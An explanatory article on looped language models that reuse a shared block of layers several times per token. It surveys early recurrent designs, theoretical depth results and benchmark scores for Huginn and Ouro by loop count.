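# Test-time compute through repeated passes: when running the same network again improves reasoning

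## What does it mean to run the same network again?

A looped model is a neural network that applies one block of its layers several times in a row before it produces an output. The repetition gives the network more computation on a problem without adding weights. The idea is old, but it has attracted new interest from developers of large language models, who want to improve a model's reasoning when it is used, after training has fixed its size. Computation done at that stage is called test-time compute. Researchers still disagree about how far repetition can substitute for a larger network, and on which problems.

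A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, the internal state, and passes that state through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the state using parameters, the stored numbers that training adjusts. Attention layers, a common kind, also use the states of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a probability for each possible next token. In an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has its own parameters and runs once per token. Such a fixed-depth model applies the same number of layers to easy and hard tokens. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) points out that any extra computation has to come from extra tokens or a change to the architecture.

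Researchers count computation in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) uses the usual estimate that an ordinary model needs about two FLOPs per parameter to process a token and about six to train on it. The paper compares models by validation loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each actual next token in text held out from its training data. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 5 percent. Generating text also takes memory, because the model stores attention data, called keys and values, from all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

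### The looped design

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built their looped language model, Huginn, from three parts, and several later models share the layout. An opening block P encodes the input x as a representation e. A shared block R then revises the internal state s a chosen number of times, and that number is the loop count, r. A closing block C turns the final state into next-token probabilities p. In symbols:

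e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

The middle line is the loop. R uses the same weights on every pass, and only the state it receives changes. The starting state s₀ doesn't need to contain anything useful. Huginn starts from random numbers, and *Solve the Loop* (2026) lists zeros as another common choice.

The encoded input e enters R at every pass, which is called input injection. An old method for finding square roots shows why this helps. To find the square root of a, take a guess g, replace it with the average of g and a/g, and repeat. For a = 2 and a first guess of 1, the next guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. The rule stays the same, but every step uses a as well as the latest guess. Without a, the rule could not correct a guess towards √2 rather than √3. The true root is also a fixed point, a state that another pass leaves unchanged. Geiping and colleagues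 make the same case with gradient descent, which minimises a function in many small steps and needs the data at each one.

A trained block has no such formula written into it. Training alone determines what R does, and the design doesn't guarantee that repeated passes will converge on an answer. Not all looped models use input injection. *One Model to Loop Them All* (Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes Ouro, which repeats its entire stack of layers, with no separate opening or closing block, and receives the input only at the start.

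### Parameters, passes and written tokens

A small model with 2 opening layers, 4 shared layers and 2 closing layers stores 8 layers. If the shared layers run r times, the model's effective depth, the number of layer computations that a token goes through, is 2 + 4r + 2, or 4 + 4r. At r = 1 the effective depth is 8, the same as for an ordinary 8-layer model, and at r = 8 it is 36. Huginn has the same layout, with very wide layers, and its effective depth at r = 32 is 132. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that effective depth is the number of layers that run once plus r times the number of shared layers.

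Running a block again takes as many FLOPs as running a new block of the same size, as Schwethelm and colleagues stress. At r = 8 the small model therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as a fixed-depth model with 36 layers of equal width. But it has fewer unique parameters (stored weights, counted once however often the model uses them), with 8 layers' worth instead of 36. Its KV cache is not automatically smaller, because looped models normally keep a separate cache for each pass through the shared attention layers, as Ladhak and colleagues note.

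An 8-layer model can also do more computation by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning produced as tokens before the answer. Each of those tokens takes another run through the whole network. The table compares the options for a one-token answer, leaving out the computation needed to read the question.

| How the model gets its computation | Layers stored | Layer computations per token | Tokens generated | Layer computations in all |
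|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer model, no extra computation | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| More parameters: 36 different layers | 36 | 36 | 1 | 36 |
| More passes: r = 8 | 8 | 36 | 1 | 36 |
| More written tokens: 4 of reasoning, then the answer | 8 | 8 | 5 | 40 |

The last two rows use similar amounts of arithmetic, but they carry intermediate results forward differently. A model that writes its reasoning must reduce its final state to one chosen token at every step. The next run starts again at the bottom layer with that token, and although attention can still read the cache, the top layers' results reach the bottom layers only through the written text. A looped model carries its whole state from one pass to the next as numbers. This is latent reasoning, which no one can read as text. Geiping and colleagues think it wasteful to force every intermediate step into a single word, and they propose recurrence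 as a third way to improve models, alongside parameter count and written reasoning. Ladhak and colleagues liken the loop count to the reasoning-effort setting of a chain-of-thought model, except that raising it generates no extra tokens. It does increase the computation for every token, including those in the question.

The phrase "more forward passes" blurs this distinction. A forward pass usually means one run of the whole network from input to output, so a model that writes a longer chain of thought makes more of them. People also use the phrase for a model that repeats some of its layers within a single run. From here on, a *pass* means one application of the shared block to the internal state, and a looped model makes r passes per token. We count written reasoning in tokens. A comparison is *compute-matched* if both models use the same number of FLOPs.

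### Early versions of the idea

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network determine its own number of steps. Recurrent networks of the time made one update for each item of input. Graves allowed several, added an output unit that signalled when to stop, and penalized extra steps during training. In a parity test, the network received 64 numbers at once, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and had to determine whether the number of 1s was odd. Limited to a single step, it was wrong almost 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With repetition and a light enough penalty, the mean error fell below 5 percent. The method brought no large gain in predicting Wikipedia text character by character, though the network spent more steps at hard places such as the gaps between words.

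Two years later, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) brought repetition to the transformer in *Universal Transformers*, and *Looped Actor* (2026) calls their model the first looped transformer. Older recurrent networks repeat along the sequence, with one update per word, while the Universal Transformer repeats over depth, revising the states of all positions together at each step. With a fixed number of steps, it is a transformer whose layers all share one set of parameters. Dehghani and colleagues trained it on strings of 40 digits and tested it on strings of 400. It copied 35 percent of the long strings without error and reversed 46 percent, compared with 3 and 6 percent for a standard transformer. Both models mostly failed at addition, where the Universal Transformer got 2 percent right and the standard transformer got none.

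The same team tested the model on questions about short stories, using a halting rule like Graves's to decide when to stop making passes. The model averaged 2.3 steps on questions that depended on one fact and 3.8 on those that depended on three. The Universal Transformer also beat a standard transformer at English-to-German translation by 0.9 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The two models had the same number of parameters, but that comparison favors the looped model because a shared block with as many parameters as a whole stack takes more arithmetic when it runs several times.

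In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) observed that repeated layers tend to settle at a fixed point, with each pass changing the state less than the one before. Instead of running the passes, they used a numerical root-finding method to solve directly for the end state, the s that satisfies s = R(e, s). Training normally requires storing the results of every layer, but a deep equilibrium model needs only the end state, which cut training memory by up to 88 percent. On a standard text benchmark, the model slightly outperformed a comparable 18-layer transformer, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 23.2 against 23.6, but it took about 2.8 times as long to train and 1.8 times as long to run.

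### From small mazes to large ones

None of this work focused mainly on running a network for more passes than it was trained with, but Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) did in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*. They trained image-processing networks with a shared block on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9, then tested them on 10,000 mazes of size 13×13. Given a picture of a maze, the network had to mark every pixel as on or off the shortest path, and a single wrong pixel made the whole answer wrong. Networks trained with 20 passes solved about half of the larger mazes with 20 passes and more than 70 percent with 25, without retraining.

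Although 25 passes make a deeper network than 20, the team's results on other tasks suggest that depth alone does not explain this result. One task was to compute the running parity of a string of bits, meaning whether the number of ones up to each position is odd. Looped networks trained on 32-bit strings solved more than 90 percent of longer strings when given extra passes. Fixed-depth networks with up to 528 layers learned the 32-bit strings well, but the best of them solved only 53 percent of 40-bit strings. The looped network's intermediate outputs also suggested that it was following a procedure, since it settled the early bits first and moved down the string, much as a simple program would. Extra passes brought modest gains on chess puzzles harder than those in training.

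The reported accuracies are partly due to selection, because the team took each answer from the pass at which the network was most confident. More passes helped only on harder problems. On mazes and strings of the size used in training, they lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, took the method much further. Earlier networks broke down if they ran for too long, which the team called overthinking. To fix this, they added input injection, which they called recall, and changed the training. The network ran for a random number of passes and then had to improve on whatever state it had reached, so it could not tie its behaviour to particular pass numbers. Still trained only on 9×9 mazes, the networks solved 97 percent of 59×59 mazes. Without the new training routine they solved 83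 percent, and without recall they failed. On 201×201 mazes they got 74 percent exactly right, and most of the misses were off by a single pixel.

One experiment shows the effect of input injection, also called recall, which gives the network the original input again at every pass. Researchers ran a network on one maze for 50 passes, then replaced its internal state with the state from a different maze. The network with recall still solved the original maze. A network without recall has only its internal state to work from, so after the swap it can only produce an answer for the wrong maze.

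Bansal and colleagues took these results as evidence that the networks had learned a scalable algorithm. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested that interpretation on the best of the maze networks. Given 3,000 passes, the network solved every test maze up to 99×99. But all the earlier mazes had started from a dead end and contained no closed loops. When the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy fell from 100 to 72 percent even at 9×9, and more passes did not restore it. When mazes contained closed loops, accuracy dropped steeply, and nothing changed after the thirtieth pass.

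On 98.8 percent of 143,000 mazes, the network's outputs matched those of a textbook method that fills in dead ends until only the path remains. This explains why the network had trouble with closed loops, which have no dead end to fill, but not why it failed on mazes with an open start, which the method can handle. So the network had learned something close to an algorithm, and extra passes helped it solve larger mazes of the kind it was trained on, but not mazes of another kind. Retraining with even a tiny share of closed-loop mazes made networks much better at solving them, but no better at extrapolating.

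## Why might repetition replace parameters?

The argument for looped models is that many reasoning problems need the depth of a large network but not its parameters. It has three premises:

1. Many reasoning problems come down to a few operations applied many times, with each step using the result of the last. A network needs depth to solve them.
2. The operations are the same at every step, so the layers that perform them can share weights.
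3. Training can find those shared weights.

If all of this is right, a small block run many times should perform as well on such problems as a fixed-depth model of the same effective depth, while using far fewer parameters.

### Three artificial tasks

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, tested that prediction on problems a program can generate. They compared each looped model with a fixed-depth model that had the same number of parameters, and with a larger one that used the same compute. The first task was to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps. The second, called p-hop, used a sequence of 256 letters from an alphabet of four. Starting from the last letter, the model has to find that letter's previous occurrence, move to the letter just after it, and repeat this p times. The third task used school-style maths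 problems in symbols, where each quantity depends on others and all arithmetic is modulo 7. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest looped models, which had one layer.

| Task | One layer, one pass | One layer, several passes | Separate layers, compute-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0 | 99.6 (12 passes) | 100.0 (12 layers) |
| p-hop with 32 hops | 49.0 | 99.5 (6 passes) | 99.6 (6 layers) |
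| Symbolic maths problems | 24.5 | 73.2 (8 passes) | 73.2 (8 layers) |

On these tasks, extra parameters added almost nothing once the model had enough depth. The maths result is weaker evidence for this, because extra depth also soon stopped helping. Four separate layers already scored 71.3 percent, and running them twice raised the score only to 71.6. For addition, the team reported the best of three training runs because they wanted to know what the models could express. Every looped model ran for the number of passes it had trained with, so the experiment shows that passes can replace layers but didn't test whether a user can add passes later. The team also found that in language models trained on ordinary text, looping helped reasoning much more than memorization.

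### Why constant depth is a limit

Complexity theory offers a reason why depth should matter so much. Theorists model parallel computation with circuits, networks of simple gates that turn input bits into output bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. This is the number of steps that must happen in sequence, however many processors are available. A threshold gate checks whether the number of ones among its inputs reaches a set value. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when, as the input grows, their depth stays constant and their size grows at most polynomially.

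Transformers with a constant number of layers fit inside this class. Each layer updates all tokens at once, and a few levels of threshold gates can do its sums and comparisons, so a constant number of layers gives a circuit of constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved this for transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the limit to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice. If some common but unproved conjectures hold, no such transformer can determine exactly, for inputs of every length, whether a path connects two points in a graph. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that transformers have this limit for the same reason they train quickly on modern hardware, which is that they do so little in sequence.

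The limit does not apply to any single input size, so a model can solve short instances of a problem that it cannot solve in general. The limit also applies to looped models if the loop count is constant. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) gives the general rule that if a circuit of depth d can compute one pass, a circuit with depth proportional to r × d can compute r passes. If r is constant, the total depth is constant too. A fixed-depth model can imitate any looped model of the same effective depth by storing identical weights in each repeated layer. The advantage of looping is that r can grow with the input without changing the weights.

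### Following 1,024 pointers in 10 passes

How fast r has to grow depends on the method. Suppose that each item in a list points to another item, and the task is to start at one item and follow 1,024 pointers. The obvious method takes 1,024 steps, one after another. A faster method has every item update its pointer at the same time, by the rule

next(x) ← next(next(x)).

Each item looks up the item it points to and copies the pointer it finds there. Here is the method on a chain of eight pointers, A → F → C → H → B → G → D → E → Z, where Z marks the end and points to itself.

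| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (1 step ahead) | F | G | H | E | Z | C | D | B |
| After pass 1 (2 steps) | C | D | B | Z | Z | H | E | G |
| After pass 2 (4 steps) | B | Z | D | Z | Z | G | Z | E |
| After pass 3 (8 steps) | Z | Z | Z | Z | Z | Z | Z | Z |

A starts by pointing to F, and F points to C, so after the first pass A points to C, two steps ahead. The first pass also moves C's pointer two steps ahead, to B, so after the second pass A points to B. After the third, A points eight steps ahead, to Z. Every pass doubles the distance, so 10 passes cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps. For a distance that isn't a power of two, such as 1,000 steps, the model also stores a current position and moves it only by the jumps of 8, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 that add up to 1,000.

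The rule suits a transformer because attention lets every token look up another token at once. It also suits a looped transformer because the rule is the same on every pass, so one set of weights can carry it out. The method saves time but takes more work, since all thousand or so items update their pointers on each of the 10 passes, which makes about 10,000 lookups instead of 1,024.

### What theorists have proved about growing depth

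*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a looped transformer can recognize any regular language if its loop count grows with the logarithm of the input length n. About log₂ n passes through a block of eight layers, followed by nine closing layers, are enough. Regular languages are the patterns, such as parity, that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check while reading from left to right.

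They also proved that a two-layer block can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph with n points in log₂ n passes. For every pair of points, the block records whether a path up to a certain length joins them, and each pass doubles that length. Point i can reach point j if i can reach some midpoint k and k can reach j. Unlike a pointer, which has only one target, a point in a graph can have many neighbors, so the block has to check every midpoint for every pair. Each check gets its own blank token, so the construction needs n³ of them, or a million for a graph with 100 points. The proof shows that few weights and few sequential steps are enough, but the construction requires too much arithmetic to be practical for large graphs.

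An ordinary model with separate layers can use the same construction, but it needs 18 + 2 log₂ n layers, rounded up, for a graph of n points. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers can handle graphs of up to 128 points and 80 layers can handle up to 2.1 billion. A large fixed-depth model therefore already has enough depth for any graph that would fit in its input, but it has no way to use fewer layers on small graphs and more on large ones.

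Saunshi and colleagues proved results that bear more directly on the argument about parameters. One concerns combining n elements of a finite group, which generalizes problems such as running parity. A single layer can do this in log₂ n passes, rounded up, by merging neighboring elements in pairs. Its weights store the group's whole multiplication table, and its width has to grow slightly with n to keep track of positions. They also proved that a one-layer block can reproduce a fixed-depth transformer with L layers, R of them distinct, in L passes. The block has to contain all R distinct layers side by side and switch on the right one in each pass, so the looped version is much smaller if 32 layers repeat three designs, but not if all 32 differ.

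The argument has limits even in theory. Recalling a fact doesn't involve repeating a rule, and the fact has to be stored somewhere. Other problems, such as solving linear equations or working out the output of a given circuit, do repeat a rule but seem to have no shortcut like doubling. Merrill and Sabharwal note that, under another standard conjecture, no transformer whose depth grows only logarithmically can solve these problems in general. A looped model could still step through them, but it would need far more passes as the problem grew.

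### What training finds

A construction proves that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed.

Some of the best evidence that training can discover doubling comes from fixed-depth models. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that a transformer can make k hops in the p-hop task with log₂ k + 2 layers, rounding the logarithm down. They then trained models with two to six layers on up to 16 hops. The four-layer model could make 4 hops, the five-layer model 8 and the six-layer model 16, and the attention patterns resembled those in the proof. Merrill and Sabharwal found a similar relation in fixed-depth models trained to track the order of five objects through a long series of shuffles. Each doubling of the series length required about 4.8 more layers. Neither experiment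 shared weights between layers, but Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single shared layer can do the p-hop task with the same number of passes. For 32 hops that is seven passes, one more than their trained model used to reach 99.5 percent accuracy.

When a model has plenty of layers, training may produce a slower method. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave transformers a task much like the pointer example. The prompt listed the links of a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order, and the model had to name the node a given number of steps, up to 15, from a starting point. The team trained simple classifiers to read the intermediate nodes from the internal state of a four-layer block that ran eight times. The nodes became readable one after another over successive passes, so the model was following the links one at a time rather than doubling the distance it covered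 with each step. It didn't need the faster method because four layers run eight times give 32 layer computations, more than enough for 15 single steps.

The same experiment tested whether sharing weights makes such a method easier to learn. The result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment. At a rate of 0.001, the looped model learned the task in all five training runs, while a 32-layer fixed-depth model with eight times the parameters never did. At 0.0003 the fixed-depth model succeeded in four runs out of five, and at 0.0001 each model succeeded only once. Separate layers could evidently learn the task, but over a narrower range of learning rates. The two models' weights were also initialized differently, which may explain some of the gap. Neither model did well on a ring of 32 nodes, where the best looped run got as far as six steps and the fixed-depth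 model never got past one.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, also found that models tended to need as many passes as a problem had steps. In one task, deciding whether one point in a graph can reach another, the model could attend only to neighboring points, so it could not use doubling. On two other tasks, nested logic and relations described in text, looped models scored no more than two percentage points below fixed-depth models with 4 to 6.4 times as many parameters, on problems deeper than those in training.

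Training can also produce a rule that is only approximately right. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived mathematically what a much simplified looped transformer learns when trained to mark which points of a graph are connected. In their model, each pass triples the distance that information travels. If the number of passes used in training leaves some of that spreading unfinished, the weights with the lowest training error combine the exact rule with a slight uniform guess that all points are connected. Extra passes then spread real information further, but they also amplify the guess, until the model reports connections that do not exist. A model trained with three passes on paths of 4 points solved paths of 16 points perfectly with six passes, but failed with fewer or more. Training with more passes reduces the error and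 widens the useful range.

### Combining facts stored in the weights

In most of these tasks the prompt contained all the information the model needed. But a language model often has to combine facts it learned in training, which is another reason to share weights. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to retrieve John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. A fixed-depth model tends to look up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its higher ones. If training stored the fact about Lennon's spouse only in the lower layers, the model has already passed those layers by the time it needs the fact. A looped model goes through the same layers again, so every stored fact is available at each step.

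Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this explanation with 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but only 95 percent of the facts also appeared in two-step questions. The test questions combined two facts from the remaining 5 percent. A four-layer block that ran twice learned to answer these questions, though only long after it had memorized its training examples. A four-layer model without looping failed completely, as did an eight-layer one that used the same amount of compute as the looped model. Running the block four times instead of twice cut the training time from about 7,000 rounds through the data to about 2,000.

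The team then asked whether extra passes would let a model combine more facts than it had in training. They used 200 entities and 10 relations, and lengthened the questions by one step whenever a model reached 95 percent accuracy. A model trained with eight passes learned to answer questions of up to 16 steps. It couldn't answer longer ones with eight passes, but with more passes it could answer questions of up to 24 steps. A model trained with six passes learned 13 steps and reached 17 with more passes. Models trained with four passes or fewer gained nothing from running longer. Fixed-depth models with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned to answer only shorter questions than looped models of the same effective depth, and could not answer questions longer than those they had learned.

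Part of the difference between six and eight passes came from the training data, since the eight-pass model had seen longer questions. But the number of passes in training also mattered. When Kohli and colleagues trained both models on questions of up to 12 steps, the six-pass model could handle up to 14 steps and the eight-pass model up to 19. Models trained with a varying number of passes, between two and eight, handled about as many steps on this data as those trained with a constant eight, and varying the number allowed models to learn longer chains when the data included them.

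For the model trained with a varying loop count, accuracy on longer questions stopped improving at about 15 passes. In all the models, the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grew for a while and then shrank as the passes continued. Input injection, which had prevented this kind of overthinking in the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues, did not prevent it here. The results also depended on a special initialization that made the block leave its state unchanged at the start of training. Without it, the benefit ranged from none to clear across five runs of a five-pass model that differed only in their random starting weights.

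In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on questions of up to 40 steps seemed to answer questions of 80. To check this, Kohli and colleagues replaced parts of the internal state with values from an unrelated question and watched which replacements changed the answer. Only replacements near the end of the question had much effect. The last few relations in that set of facts nearly determined the answer, so the models had learned to ignore most of the chain. The researchers removed this shortcut by rebuilding the facts so that each relation paired every entity with a different one. The longest questions the models could answer then fell from 80 steps to the 24 reported above.

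## Do language models trained to loop improve with more passes?

Looped language models score higher when they make more passes, at least up to about the number used in training. How much looping itself helps is less clear, because researchers have measured the improvement against very different baselines. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues describe as the first recurrent-depth language model of its scale, illustrates both points.

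### Training Huginn

The team trained Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens of text with a large share of code and mathematics. They used the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and had enough computing time for only one full run. They drew r at random for each small batch of text so that the model would work at many loop counts. The draws averaged 32, with most below that and a few much higher.

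Long loops make training expensive. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Backpropagation, the standard method for finding gradients, works backwards from the loss through every layer computation and needs the stored results of each one. The shared weights of a looped model affect the loss once per pass, so their gradient is a sum:

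gradient = g₁ + g₂ + … + gᵣ

Here gᵢ is the part that comes from using the weights in pass i. Truncated backpropagation keeps only the last few terms. Geiping and colleagues kept eight, so for r = 32 they used

gradient ≈ g₂₅ + g₂₆ + … + g₃₂

and treated the state after pass 24 as a fixed input. The first 24 passes still ran, but only forwards, at about a third of the cost, and the memory needed for training no longer grew with r. The opening block still received gradients, because its output enters every pass, including the last eight. The price is that training gets no direct information about how a change in an early pass would affect a much later one. It relies on the same weights serving both.

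Two attempts failed before the final run. In the first, each pass made the states of different tokens more alike, until the model had the same state for every token in the text and stopped improving. The second attempt avoided this problem, but its predictions were equally good with 1 pass and with 32, because the model had learned early in training to ignore the state it received from the previous pass. For the third run, the team brought back extra normalization layers, which keep the scale of the state steady, and cut the peak learning rate to a tenth of its original value. Tests on small models had not revealed these problems, since nearly every setup worked at that size.

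Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, found a similar failure in a model that learns when to stop looping. Early in training, the model learned to stop after the first pass. From then on it trained as an ordinary transformer, although the training loss looked normal throughout.

### What the 50-billion figure means

Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn keeps improving up to a computation load equivalent to 50 billion parameters. The figure comes from counting a parameter each time the model uses it. About 1.5 billion of Huginn's parameters are in the layers that run once, another 1.5 billion are in the shared block, and the remaining 0.5 billion hold the token embeddings, which the count leaves out. At 32 passes, the total is

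1.5 billion + 32 × 1.5 billion = 49.5 billion.

Processing a token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as in a fixed-depth model with 50 billion parameters. Truncation reduced the compute needed for training to about that of a 32-billion-parameter model, by the team's estimate.

Although Huginn can use as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model, it doesn't perform like one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, it scored 38.2 percent with 32 passes. OLMo-7B, an open fixed-depth model with 7 billion parameters, scored 40.3 percent, and a later version, OLMo 2, scored 57.4 percent. Huginn clearly beat the first OLMo-7B at mathematics, however. The comparison is not entirely fair to looping, since both OLMo models trained on at least three times as many tokens, and Geiping and colleagues skipped two usual steps: tuning the data mixture and lowering the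 learning rate at the end of training.

### Huginn's scores by loop count

The table gives accuracy in percent on four multiple-choice tests. ARC-Easy is the easier companion to ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and MMLU contains exam questions from many academic subjects. Guessing would score about 25 on each.

| Passes | Parameters applied per token | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
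|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 billion | 34.89 | 24.06 | 29.34 | 23.60 |
| 4 | 7.5 billion | 57.19 | 22.95 | 36.07 | 23.32 |
| 8 | 13.5 billion | 66.07 | 32.50 | 45.08 | 24.88 |
| 16 | 25.5 billion | 68.43 | 34.38 | 48.65 | 29.21 |
| 32 | 49.5 billion | 69.91 | 38.23 | 65.21 | 31.38 |

Scores rise with the number of passes, but the gains come at different points on different benchmarks. ARC-Easy gains little after 8 passes, while MMLU stays at chance until 16. The jump on HellaSwag between 16 and 32 passes is suspicious, because Geiping and colleagues also report that HellaSwag nears its peak after 8. The most likely explanation is that the 32-pass row corrects for the length of the answer options and the rows for 4 to 16 passes do not. If so, part of the final gain on ARC-Challenge may also come from the change in scoring.

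The largest change was on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model saw eight worked examples and wrote out its reasoning before each answer, so the extra passes added to a chain of thought rather than replacing it. It solved none of the problems with one pass. With 32 passes, it solved 34.8 percent under strict scoring, which requires the answer in a set format, and 42.1 percent under flexible scoring, which accepts the number wherever it appears. A version of Huginn that averaged the weights of many late checkpoints reached 38.6 percent (strict) and 47.2 percent (flexible) with 64 passes, so the model still worked at twice the average depth used in training.

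The useful number of passes also depended on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt contained only the question. It levelled off at about 20 passes with one solved example and at about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The team suggests that the model uses the extra passes to draw more information from a longer prompt.

### Why a single pass is a weak baseline

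Huginn's gains look very large when measured from one pass (r = 1), mostly because the model can't finish its computation that early. It starts from random numbers and was almost never trained to predict after just one pass. Between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, its single-pass scores hardly changed, while its 32-pass scores rose steeply.

A better baseline is a model trained to answer in one pass. Geiping and colleagues built one with the same architecture, data and number of parameters as Huginn, and trained it on 180 billion tokens. It scored 46.4 percent on ARC-Easy. At the same stage of training, Huginn scored 34.0 percent with one pass and 53.6 percent with 32. Looping therefore raised the score by about 7 points, rather than the roughly 20 between Huginn's own two scores. On GSM8K, under strict scoring, the baseline solved 1.8 percent of problems and Huginn solved 9.0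 percent.

Even this comparison gives looping an advantage. The twin had as many parameters as Huginn but did about a sixteenth of the arithmetic per token, and it used roughly a tenth as much compute per training token. The result is good evidence that a model of a given size gets better if it loops. It doesn't show whether a larger model without loops would have made better use of the same computation, because Geiping and colleagues did not train one.

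### Ouro and its larger rivals

Ouro, the next large looped model, was trained on almost ten times as much text. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions on 7.7 trillion tokens, one with 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and one with 2.6 billion in 48. They started with eight passes, but the loss kept spiking, so after 3 trillion tokens they cut the number to four and kept it there. At that point they made the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's 24 layers.

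Ouro also makes a prediction after every pass, and its training loss averages the losses on these predictions, weighted by a learned probability of stopping at each pass. Even the first pass therefore gets some training in producing an answer. This may be one reason the smaller Ouro model scores 41 percent on MMLU with one pass, while Huginn scores at chance.

With four passes, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored about as well as Qwen3-4B, a fixed-depth model from Alibaba with nearly three times as many parameters. It scored higher on GSM8K (78.9 percent to 72.9) and lower on MMLU (67.4 to 73.2). The 2.6-billion-parameter model beat Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (55.7 to 53.7), and lost narrowly on GSM8K. The widest gap was on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where the larger Ouro model scored 90.9 and Qwen3-8B scored 62.3.

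Zhu and colleagues conclude that looping makes parameters two to three times as effective. It doesn't make computation more effective, because four passes through the whole stack apply roughly 5 billion parameters per token in the smaller Ouro and 10 billion in the larger, slightly more than the models they were compared with. The training data also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the loop. Qwen3 was trained on almost five times as many tokens, but the last stage of Ouro's training used a large collection of questions with worked solutions, which could account for much of its lead on MATH500.

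The team then trained both models further on long written solutions, producing versions called Ouro-Thinking. The table shows how their accuracy, in percent, changes with the number of passes. OlympiadBench and AIME are collections of competition problems.

| Passes | 1.4B base, MMLU | 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 2.2 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
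| 2 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 68.6 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 50.7 |
| 4 (trained depth) | 67.5 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 49.3 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 46.0 |
| 7 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 57.6 | 38.0 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 39.3 | 24.3 |

The second pass brings most of the improvement, and the fourth adds a point or less. Beyond the four passes used in later training, the base model declines slowly, but the larger Thinking model loses about half its accuracy by the eighth pass. Ouro used eight passes for its first 3 trillion training tokens, so whatever ability it had to run that long was lost in the later training. Running Ouro with fewer passes saves computation, but running it with many more does not improve its answers.

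### Looped models against fixed-depth twins

Marchenko and colleagues repeated Ouro's design under controlled conditions. They trained a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters and four passes, a fixed-depth model of the same size, and a fixed-depth model with 3.9 billion parameters and 72 layers, all on the same 310 billion tokens. The larger fixed-depth model does as much arithmetic per token as three passes of the looped model. The table gives scores on five of their twelve benchmarks. MATH500 is a subset of MATH, and DROP tests reading comprehension, often with some arithmetic.

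| Model | Layer computations per token | GSM8K | MATH | DROP | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-depth, 1.4B | 24 | 69.1 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 46.5 | 57.3 |
| Looped 1.4B, 1 pass | 24 | 60.7 | 44.2 | 22.2 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| Looped 1.4B, 2 passes | 48 | 76.5 | 60.9 | 45.0 | 52.6 | 56.9 |
| Looped 1.4B, 3 passes | 72 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| Looped 1.4B, 4 passes | 96 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
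| Fixed-depth, 3.9B | 72 | 82.8 | 64.5 | 58.6 | 58.2 | 67.9 |

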